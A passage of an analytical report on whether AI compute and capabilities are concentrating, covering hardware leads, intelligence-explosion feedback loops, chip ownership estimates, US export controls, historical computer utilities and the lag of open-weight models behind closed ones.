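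Installation is getting faster. Nvidia says it has cut the assembly of one compute tray from nearly two hours to five minutes, according to The Decoder's *GTC 2026*. A rack has 18 of these trays, which saves more than a day of work per rack. Nvidia and Foxconn also plan to deliver seven racks in a single container, which Nvidia says could cut construction from about six months to as little as 14 days. The 14-day figure assumes a prepared site, so the gain goes to companies that already have land, power and cooling, not to those still waiting for a grid connection.

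For any kind of hardware, the length of the first holder's lead depends on how much longer its rivals have to wait. That may be weeks if both buy from the same supplier, or around three years if the rival has to design its own chip. If a new device needed its own factory, its owner might have years without competition, but would first have to wait years for the factory to be built.

### Ten firms and one better chip

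To see how much those weeks or years matter, suppose ten firms each hold 10 units of compute and buy 10 more every year. If one firm alone then gets chips that are five times better for the same money, its yearly purchase is worth 50 units. Price-performance has recently improved 1.5-fold a year, so a fivefold jump equals about four years of progress.

| Situation | First firm | Each other firm | First firm's share |
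|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| After one exclusive year | 60 | 20 | 25% |
| After two exclusive years | 110 | 30 | 29% |
| After one exclusive year and one open year | 110 | 70 | 15% |
| After two exclusive years and one open year | 160 | 80 | 18% |

If the first firm has the chip to itself for a year, its share of all compute rises from a tenth to a quarter, three times as much as any rival's. If everyone can buy the chip in the second year, the first firm's share falls to about 15 per cent, 1.6 times as much as any rival's. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, as in the previous section, a threefold lead in compute equals about nine and a half months of efficiency gains, and a 1.6-fold lead equals about four months.

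For a chip that is k times better, n exclusive years and then m open ones, the first firm's share is:

share = (1 + k(n + m)) / (1 + k(n + m) + 9(1 + n + km))

While the chip is exclusive, its quality matters a lot. After a year, a tenfold chip would take the first firm to 38 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for the fivefold chip. Once sales open, the length of the exclusive period matters more, because the other firms can buy the same chip. After one exclusive year and one open year, the tenfold chip leaves the first firm with 16 per cent, hardly more than the fivefold chip does, and even an infinitely good chip would leave it with only 18 per cent. A second exclusive year with the fivefold chip, before the open year, would also leave it with 18 per cent.

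A head start like Microsoft's has little effect. If the exclusive period lasts one month, the first firm's share peaks at 12.7 per cent and falls to 10.5 per cent by the end of the year.

The example leaves out changes in budgets, which could matter more than the chip. If all ten firms double their purchases in the second, open year, the first firm's share falls to 13 per cent, because the new chips far outweigh the old stock. If only the first firm doubles its purchases, perhaps using profits from its exclusive year, it keeps 20 per cent. A temporary hardware lead lasts longest when the firm that holds it can earn money from it and buy more hardware than its rivals.

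### Three feedback loops

The ten firms wait for someone else to improve the chips. Forethought considers what happens if AI itself does the improving. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task could design still better machines, and set off an "intelligence explosion". Forethought splits this into three feedback loops:

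- **Software:** AI finds better training methods, data and ways of using models, which produce better AI.
- **Chip technology:** AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and better AI runs on the resulting chips.
- **Chip production:** AI and robots build the factories and run them, down to mining the raw materials, so that the quantity of chips grows.

Forethought expects AI to take over software first, because the work is entirely digital and AI developers have all the data on it, and chip production last, because it needs advanced robots. Software would still be improving when the other feedback loops start, so their effects would combine. That gives three kinds of intelligence explosion: software alone, software with chip technology, and all three together.

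Automating a loop speeds up progress at first, but progress keeps accelerating only if the returns to research are high enough. Let r be the number of times output doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In the simplest model, where AI does all the research and its effort grows in step with its output, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Doublings therefore get faster if r is above 1 and slower if it is below 1.

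Forethought uses an estimate by Davidson and Houlden that each doubling of research inputs yields 1.2 doublings in software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At 1.2, each software doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the last, but at 0.4 each takes almost three times as long, so progress slows and the explosion ends. Past chip research looks better, with about five doublings of computing per dollar for each doubling of research inputs. But those inputs include laboratories and equipment, and AI would supply only the thinking, so the figure for AI-driven chip research should be lower. The case for production is the simplest, since twice as many robots can build twice as many robots.

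| What AI improves | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months, to train a model | 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| Software and chip technology | Many months, to print chips | 75% | 10¹⁸-fold |
| Software, chip technology and production | Years, to build factories | 90% | 10²³-fold |

The percentages apply only once AI has fully automated the work, and they don't account for obstacles such as regulation and war. Forethought calls its numbers very rough. The last column estimates how much further each area could improve before reaching physical limits, using only energy available on Earth. If extra compute keeps increasing AI's abilities as it has so far, software could produce about four more jumps the size of the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, chip technology two more, and production another two to five.

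Forethought finds three scenarios plausible. In the gradual scenario, progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and doesn't accelerate until AI runs the whole supply chain. In the bumpy scenario, software improves about a thousandfold in a burst, then stalls until the slower feedback loops catch up. In the rapid scenario, software improves a millionfold or more within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips.

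Forethought concludes that power would be most concentrated if software alone drove progress. Whoever started with the most chips and the best algorithms, most likely in the United States, would move fastest, and one company might get far ahead. If progress also needed better chips, suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have leverage. Power would spread further, to countries that can build quickly, such as China and the Gulf states, if progress needed many more factories, mines and power stations.

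### Would better hardware concentrate power or spread it?

Forethought asks whose cooperation AI progress would need, while the concern is about who would have the resulting AI and who would have to rely on them. Forethought's conclusion therefore conflicts less than it seems to with the expectation that gains in hardware will concentrate power. If progress depends on chips, the leading developer can't act alone, because it needs what ASML, TSMC and the memory makers each supply. A hospital or a small state gains little from this, because it would still rely on a few suppliers, spread over five countries instead of one.

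Forethought has the stronger case on the narrower claim that one organisation could keep better hardware to itself. A supplier with many competing customers earns more and is harder to pressure than a supplier with one, and the launch of Vera Rubin fits this. Huang said in August 2026 that a single laboratory had been driving the construction boom a year earlier, and that several were now growing in parallel. But the spread of power across the supply chain is fragile. The countries Forethought names are the United States and its partners, so a shared export policy could make them act as one supplier towards everyone else. A government that controlled one irreplaceable layer of the chain could also decide who gets the chips.

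Hardware and software gains could also combine. A software explosion would run on existing chips (an overhang in the usual sense), and Forethought says that whoever owned the most would have the advantage. In the ten-firm example, the first firm has three times as much compute as any rival at the end of its exclusive year. In an ordinary market, that lead shrinks as soon as sales open. But if AI research became fully automated at that moment, the firm could complete four rounds of training a year, each starting from a better model than the last, while its rivals waited for their chips. A short hardware lead could then give the firm a long lead in capability. The concern is most convincing in this case, but it depends on automation arriving while the firm is still ahead in hardware, and on the software loop accelerating, which Forethought gives only even odds.

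### Devices that could run AI outside data centres

New kinds of chip might disperse AI instead, by removing one of the main reasons for running it in data centres. An ordinary chip keeps most of a model's weights in separate memory and has to fetch them each time it produces a token. Data centres share this cost by *batching*, which means processing many users' requests together. Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, models the energy per token as:

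E(b) ≈ (mb + k) / b

The cost per token is k/b + m, where b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the fixed cost of fetching the weights and m is the extra cost of each request. If k is 20 times m, a lone user pays 21m per token, while a data centre handling 20 requests at once pays 2m. Organisations with the most simultaneous users can therefore run AI most cheaply.

A device that did its computing in the same place it stored a model's weights would have little data to fetch, so a single user could run a large model almost as cheaply as a data centre could. A clinic or factory could own its AI outright, and no supplier could cut it off. Olin-Ammentorp sees the main opportunity in local devices for robots, laboratories and other places that need quick responses and have limited power, and thinks researchers should worry less about cheaper arithmetic, which the chip industry is already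 pursuing hard.

Some devices might also be easy to make. Rager and Webster (2023), in *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware*, looked at networks of tiny wires that form by themselves when someone puts a drop of liquid containing the wires on an insulating surface. Making these networks doesn't require the precise printing that makes ordinary chips hard to produce. They imagined kits for researchers and later for hobbyists, which would put AI hardware beyond the control of any chipmaker. They saw this as a danger because governments would find it harder to monitor AI development, and they compared it to 3D-printed weapons.

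They also listed objections. The first was that the technology is developing too slowly to matter. They knew of no algorithm that could train a self-assembled network purely by changing its wires and junctions, and these networks had mostly short-term memory. Three years later that objection looks sound, because none of the leading brain-inspired processors that Katti and colleagues compare with Nvidia's H100 is a self-assembled network.

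The chips that do appear in the comparison are efficient but tiny. Intel's Loihi 2 does 15 trillion operations per second per watt, against 5.65 trillion for the H100, but the H100 does over a hundred times as many in total. Memory is a bigger obstacle. The material that Katti and colleagues consider most promising has reached a working array of 2 kilobytes, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes. Analog parts also drift and vary from one to the next.

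Ordinary chips are improving too. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that a human brain uses about 6 joules for each word of conversation, and language models on current GPUs already use less if the operator batches requests. Digital chips have become cheaper to run by using less precise numbers, which has reduced the advantage of analog chips. Analog chips also spend energy converting signals to digital form and back.

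Katti and colleagues think brain-inspired chips are unlikely to work alongside Nvidia's in data-centre racks in the near term. They expect the chips to appear first in drones, sensors and robots, and consider a 10- to 100-fold gain in energy efficiency plausible over the next 10 to 20 years. That is 12 to 58 per cent a year, which would not be a sudden jump, since computing per dollar from ordinary chips has been growing by about 50 per cent a year. Katti's group develops some of these devices itself and has good reason to be hopeful, which makes its caution about timing more credible.

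Even if the new devices succeed, they may spread the use of AI but not its development. As long as the devices run models trained on GPUs, their owners will need either open-weight models or a licence from a large developer. Established chipmakers can also take over a rival design. Groq built processors that rely on fast on-chip memory, one existing way to avoid fetching weights from far away. Nvidia now sells Groq 3 processors in racks of 256 as part of the Vera Rubin system, and its accounts for the quarter to July 2026 show a payment of $2.9 billion to Groq, Inc.

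## Who owns AI chips, and how fast chips reach other owners

Compute is much less evenly owned in reality than in the previous section's example, where ten firms began with equal amounts. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), Google alone had about a quarter, equivalent to roughly 5 million H100s, mostly from its own TPUs. Chinese companies together had just over 5 per cent, and their share had been falling.

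### How Epoch AI counts chips

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI estimates how many each designer has delivered, mostly from revenue and typical prices, and then divides them among the buyers. It assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to Google and Amazon, and Huawei's to China. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because Nvidia has many customers and rarely names them. Nvidia has said that its largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI combines this with financial analysts' estimates for each customer, and then checks the result against what those customers invested. For example, analysts' figures from 2024 gave Meta about 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre sales. Epoch AI raised this to about 13 per cent for 2025, because at 11 per cent Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking share of Meta's investment during an AI boom.

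These estimates are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives a range for each type of chip, and the high end is usually about twice the low end. It covers five chip designers and does not subtract chips that owners have retired. The H100-equivalent unit compares chips by the top speeds on their specification sheets, not by their performance in use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also assigns some data centres to a technology company even though outside investors own part of them, but this matters less here because the concern is about who controls the chips. Small differences between two companies mean little, but these weaknesses probably do not change the finding that five companies own most of the compute.

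The ownership count stops at the end of 2025, and later evidence on whether ownership is spreading is mixed. Nvidia said that its growth in the quarter to January 2026 came mainly from customers other than the hyperscalers, whose share of its data-centre revenue slipped to slightly over 50 per cent. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts shipments of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100-equivalents, double the previous quarter's figure and a tenth of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025. Google may not own all of these TPUs, because Anthropic planned to start buying some for itself in 2026.

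### Owning chips and using them

OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all the chips they use from cloud companies, and Epoch AI's ownership figures count those chips as the cloud companies' property. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half.

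Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gave firmer numbers in September. The last column of the table shows these numbers divided by 16 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's estimate of the computing capacity running at the end of 2025, assuming chips take three months to install.

| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of working compute |
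|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The five central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38 per cent of the total. If installation takes six months, only about 12 million were running, and the five used 51 per cent of them. So the five probably used less than half.

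The estimate for OpenAI is fairly reliable. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into a number of chips using the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation based on OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill gives nearly the same result. Anthropic's figure depends heavily on a memo that OpenAI, its main competitor, wrote for investors. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI guesses how much compute goes to the AI laboratories and how much to advertising, recommendations and, in Google's case, cloud customers.

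Much of the world's AI compute is used for something other than training and running the leading models, such as selecting what people see on Instagram, running open-weight models, generating images and serving smaller developers. This means that different companies often control the chips and the models, as when Amazon decides who may use its data centres and Anthropic decides who may use Claude. Google is the main exception, since it is both the largest owner of chips and a leading developer.

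### Could two developers end up using most of it?

OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI offers a deliberately simple illustration of where this could lead. Suppose two developers use 20 per cent of the world's compute between them and keep quadrupling it each year while the total keeps tripling. After t years their share is:

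share = 20% × (4/3)^t

| Years | World total | Two developers | Everyone else | Developers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 220 | 27% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 1,420 | 47% |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 3,820 | 84% |

Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80 per cent just before the end of the fifth year. Everyone else's compute still grows 48-fold over the five years, but its annual growth slows from 2.75-fold in the first year to 1.28-fold in the fifth.

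The result is sensitive to the assumed growth rate. If the two developers grew 3.5-fold a year instead of fourfold, their share would take four and a half years to double. Their share also can't keep rising for long, because after about five and a half years the two would need more chips than exist, and from then on they could grow only as fast as the chip industry. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth would then require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers that possible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

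Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI compute, so OpenAI and Anthropic could not reach 80 per cent of the total unless those two companies rented or sold them a large part of their share. Google already rents to both, and other rivals have begun to, which concentrates the use of compute without changing who owns it. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 (about 300,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year.

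### Further up the supply chain

The companies that buy AI chips are less concentrated than the suppliers needed to make them. On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, Akimitsu gives values from 1,410 for cloud services to about 10,000 for ASML's machines, with chip-design software near the lower end at 2,030. Because the index squares each share, one very large supplier determines almost the whole result. TSMC does about 90 per cent of advanced packaging, which contributes 8,100 points (0.9² × 10,000). The other tenth could add at most 100 points, if a single rival held all of it. Akimitsu leaves such remainders out, so his values are minimums.

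Epoch AI's figures allow a similar calculation for the ownership of chips. If Google has 25 per cent and the other four hyperscalers split their 46 per cent equally, the index is about 1,150. An unequal split would raise the index to at most about 1,450, because none of the four has more than Google or less than China's 5 per cent. Both values are below the American threshold of 1,800 for high concentration. The five companies together own 71 per cent of the chips, but this still leaves a customer with more choice than TSMC's customers have.

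Nvidia designed the chips that provide over 66 per cent of the AI computing capacity in use, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). That share alone gives a concentration index of about 4,400. Akimitsu puts the largest chip supplier's share at 86 per cent, which gives about 7,400. The difference is probably due to the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves, which add to the world's computing capacity but don't compete for most buyers' orders. A company that wants to own its chips therefore faces a market closer to the higher figure.

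A high index doesn't necessarily mean high prices. Akimitsu shows that when an input's price rises, the cost of the product rises in proportion to the input's share of that cost. If a metal accounts for a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling the metal's price raises the chip's cost by only 0.1 per cent. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, an index of 9,804, but gallium is a negligible part of a chip's cost. The danger is that China could cut off the supply, and in 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States. Memory, by contrast, is the most expensive component of an AI chip, so its three manufacturers can noticeably raise the price of AI as well as hold up production. In late 2025, memory was perhaps the tightest limit on AI chip production.

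Market shares also leave out the ties between companies. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses about 13,000 public documents to map relationships among some 9,700 organisations. One company can hold several roles. Google, for example, both supplies Anthropic with chips and competes with it in models. Some relationships also form circles, in which one company finances a second, which finances a third, which finances the first. A customer with several suppliers may therefore have less choice than the index suggests.

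### How quickly the stock changes hands

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling roughly every nine months. Epoch AI found that it grew about sixfold in 2023, when the first rush for Nvidia's H100 began. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's Rubin chips.

The world's stock of AI compute recently grew 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, about three-fifths of it is always less than a year old. A newcomer that bought a tenth of all new chips for one year would own about 6 per cent of the total, more than all Chinese companies combined legally owned at the end of 2025. An owner that bought none that year would lose more than half of its share. Buying early is therefore not enough to keep a large share, which weakens the concern about a temporary hardware lead. But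 keeping a large share requires enormous continued spending, which few companies other than the hyperscalers can afford.

Fast growth in the stock of chips also limits how much others gain from older ones. Developers keep using a leading chip for frontier training for years. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. If the stock continues to grow 2.6-fold a year, chips sold more than three years ago will provide only about 6 per cent of the world's compute. Older chips also cost more to run because they do less work per watt. Nvidia's B200, released in 2024, does about three times as much per watt as the A100 from 2020. A university can do useful research on second-hand A100s, but they will not give it a meaningful share of the world's compute.

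Renting spreads access much faster than buying, because a customer can start work without waiting for a building, a grid connection or a delivery from Nvidia. In 2024 an hour on one H100 cost a little over $2 on a one-year contract, down from about $3 in 2023. At $2, a thousand H100s cost about $17.5 million for a year, which many companies and most governments can afford. But prices rose about 30 per cent between the start of 2026 and May, and Epoch AI thought purchases by OpenAI and Anthropic were the most likely cause. When supply is short, rented compute goes to whoever can pay most, often the developers who already have the most.

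### Where the chips are

Customs records show where chips go but not who owns them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for the rest of the world. But American companies own many data centres abroad, so other countries control less computing power than they host. GZERO Media reports that the United States and China control 90 per cent of global computing power, and that American companies run 87 AI computing hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Governments elsewhere are financing more computing of their own, but they are starting from very little.

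A government has some leverage over a data centre on its own soil, because it can tax the building, inspect it or cut off its electricity. But it can't make a foreign owner buy the next generation of chips for the building, and within two years most of the world's compute will be newer than the chips inside.

### American export controls

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A year later it extended the limits to chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below them, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Nvidia then designed another chip for China, the H20. The US government restricted its export in April 2025 and allowed it again in July, after which China restricted imports of it. Epoch AI estimates that such chips brought in around 15 per cent of Nvidia's sales while they were legal to export.

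Since late 2025 the United States has been willing to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200, which is two generations older than Vera Rubin, to China under licence. Officials approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese customers between December 2025 and May 2026, but the records are marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). If all of them arrived and each matched an H100, they would increase the compute that Chinese companies had bought legally or made at home by the end of 2025 by roughly three-quarters. Nvidia's own forecasts assume no data-centre sales to China, which suggests that few will arrive.

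Chinese companies have had two ways around the controls. The first is smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of all the AI compute in China. The 90 per cent range is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI made two estimates that roughly agree, one from criminal charges and press reports about missing chips, and the other from the number of dealers in China and how much each one sells. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

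The second way is to rent chips abroad, which was legal. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated in October 2026 that rented overseas chips supplied 24 per cent of China's AI compute, according to Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. Legal, smuggled and rented chips together give Chinese companies a little over a tenth of the world's AI compute, about twice what the ownership figures suggest. This is a rough total of estimates from different sources.

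A Commerce Department rule released on 16 November 2026 aims to stop Chinese-owned companies from renting US AI chips abroad. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, exporters now need a licence to send chips to any data centre worldwide that will give these companies access to computing power equal to more than about 750 H100s. The same limit applies to companies from other restricted countries, including Russia and Iran. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing future supplies. Chips for commercial recommendation systems are exempt.

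The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements. That gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones there. If Malaysian data centres drop their Chinese customers, American companies may also rent the freed capacity. Strict enforcement could therefore concentrate compute further, even outside China. Enforcement is the main uncertainty, because a tighter rental market also makes smuggling more profitable.

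China's own chips are unlikely to fill the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 per cent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity.

The export controls are the clearest case of one party keeping chips from others for years. Doing so required a government with authority over a supplier that buyers could not replace. Neither Nvidia nor a hyperscaler chose to withhold the chips, and Nvidia lost sales because of the controls.

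### The computer utilities that people expected in the 1960s

People have expected computing to end up in a few hands before. In 1953 Herbert Grosch, who had worked at IBM, published a rule of thumb that became known as Grosch's law. A computer's power, he argued, rises with the square of its cost:

power = k × cost²

A machine that costs ten times as much therefore does a hundred times the work, and each calculation costs a tenth as much. Kenneth Knight's measurements in the 1960s broadly supported the rule. If the rule held, a small firm would do better to share a very large computer over a telephone line than to buy a small one.

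In 1964, engineers had recently worked out how to let many people use one computer at once, a technique called time-sharing. That year, Martin Greenberger predicted in *The Atlantic* that computing services might be as common by 2000 as the telephone was then. Douglas Parkhill's book *The Challenge of the Computer Utility* (1966) compared computing to electricity and described a service that many distant customers would share, each paying partly by use. Parkhill and other writers of the time also considered whether such utilities would become monopolies and need regulation.

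Digital Equipment Corporation was already selling small computers, having launched the PDP-8 in 1965 for about $18,000, when large computers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Intel sold the first commercial microprocessor in 1971, and IBM launched its personal computer in 1981. Mass production made small machines so cheap that Grosch's law stopped holding across the market, and Haim Mendelson found no sign of it in a 1987 study. Time-sharing companies did good business through the 1970s, then lost most of it to machines that customers owned. The change from the PDP-8 to the IBM PC took about 16 years.

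This is good evidence against assuming that today's economies of scale are permanent, and new devices could weaken them again, as the previous section described. But Grosch's law was about single machines, and a hyperscaler's millionth GPU costs about as much as its first. Today's economies of scale come from using one training run to serve every customer and from processing many requests together in a busy data centre. Cheap local chips would remove the second advantage but not the first. The owner of a minicomputer could write a payroll program on it, whereas the owner of a small AI device still needs a model trained on a very large cluster.

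Chip manufacturing is also more concentrated than it was in the mid-1970s, when several companies made microprocessors and an ambitious newcomer could still build a factory. TSMC now makes nearly all leading AI chips, whichever company designs them.

The spread of computers did not end concentration either. By the 1990s, hundreds of millions of people could own a computer, but most of those computers ran on Intel's processors and Microsoft's software. Amazon began renting out servers by the hour in 2006, and many companies went back to something close to Parkhill's utility. The 16-year wait matters most for the concern about AI. A firm that relied on a time-sharing company in 1965 could wait 16 years for a cheap machine of its own, because the time-sharing company's computers were not becoming several times more powerful every year.

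## How fast the leaders' capabilities reach everyone else

AI capabilities spread much faster than cheap computers did. In most measurements from 2026, the best open-weight models are four to eight months behind the best *closed* models, whose developers keep the weights private and sell only access. This short lag casts doubt on claim 4, that others cannot catch up, as long as companies keep publishing open-weight models and progress does not speed up sharply.

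### How a capability spreads

The quickest way to get a new capability is to pay its developer for access. A developer can open a model to customers around the world on the day of release, and they need no special hardware. But they then depend on the developer. Renting an open-weight model is safer. Almost any cloud provider can sell access to one, as Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* points out, so a customer who falls out with one host can use the same model on another.

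Users who download a model's weights no longer depend on its developer, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, benefited from this during a cyberattack. Closed models' built-in safeguards blocked its requests for help, so it used GLM, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*. But a downloaded model does not improve, so its owner still depends on a developer to publish a newer one.

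Rivals can also rediscover an advance. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own, R1, four months later (Understanding AI, *The best Chinese open-weight models*). *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead and the others work out what it did and reproduce it. A rival that does this no longer depends on the leader. Everyone else gains a second supplier if the rival sells its model, and they can have their own copy if it publishes the weights.

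Distillation is quicker than rediscovery, but the follower depends on the leader until it has collected enough examples, and again when the leader advances. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judged that distillation from Anthropic's Claude clearly contributed to Kimi K3, a large model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, but was nowhere near the full explanation for it. Copied skills may also be uneven. Kimi K3 came close to the leaders on general indices, but UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it significantly below the newest closed models in cybersecurity. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation as a possible reason.

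Cheaper chips contribute to the access effect by letting users run a better model for the same money each year. But they free a user from depending on both the developer and the cloud company only if someone has published a model that fits on chips the user can afford.

### What the measurements show

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It measured this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. This method favours open models, because an open model counted as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in just 5 per cent of statistical resamplings of the scores. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag rose to six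 months. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In an earlier study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI found a lag of three months and a difference of 7 points.

A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, or standard tests, divided the scores on each test into steps, usually of 5 percentage points. It then measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each step. Across about 110 such pairs, open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones.

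The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a lag of about two months. CAISI committed to a set of tests in advance and used a statistical model that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each AI model together, like those used to compare students who sit different exams. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

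AISI tested models' cybersecurity skills on 70 short tasks and on attacks against simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a 32-step network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. This fits the earlier argument that small differences matter more in long jobs, though AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks to test on.

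Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar cybersecurity result from October for GLM-5.3, and a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture being assembled. A model that far behind can still be very capable. GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

Two more estimates come from outside these organisations. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models, used data on the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete with a 50% success rate. Tom's Hardware reported the result in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The engineer Sebastian Raschka produced the newest figures by comparing models on the day their weights appear, using one fixed version of a general index. Head Topics summarised his figures in December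 in *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

| Source | Published | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General index, 2023–2025 | 3 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General index, 2026 | 4, or 6 under the strict rule |
| 17-benchmark analysis | 2026 | Public tests | 4–6 |
| 17-benchmark analysis | 2026 | Private tests | 8–10 |
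| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| Tom's Hardware (Mozilla) | September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |
| Head Topics (Raschka) | December 2026 | General index, at release | 2–6 |

### Why the figures disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from developers tuning their models to well-known tests. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81 per cent on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language, they scored 44 and 78 per cent. Z.ai ranked GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding ability, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

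Private tests can also exaggerate the lag. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies' mistakes can lower the scores. CAISI avoided this problem by running the models on cloud servers it controlled and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published results. It still found lags of six and eight months. The lag is probably closer to eight months than four for work unlike the published tests, which is most of the work employers want done.

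Estimates of the lag also depend on when the count starts. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored slightly above GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. GPT-5 was then eight months old, but closed models had stayed near its level for a while, and GPT-5.1 scored no higher in November 2025. Epoch AI starts counting when a closed model becomes clearly better, which makes the lag about five months. CAISI counts from the release of the matching model, so part of the gap between its eight-month estimate and Epoch AI's four-month estimate comes from the difference in definition.

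People also disagree about when a follower has caught up. DeepSeek's R1 appeared four months after o1 but scored 12 points lower on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1.

The lag between open-weight models and the leaders grows each day until a better open-weight model is released. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 when it came out, 64 days after Fable. It was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, by which time the lag had reached 93 days, Head Topics reported. Figures taken on release day therefore understate the lag.

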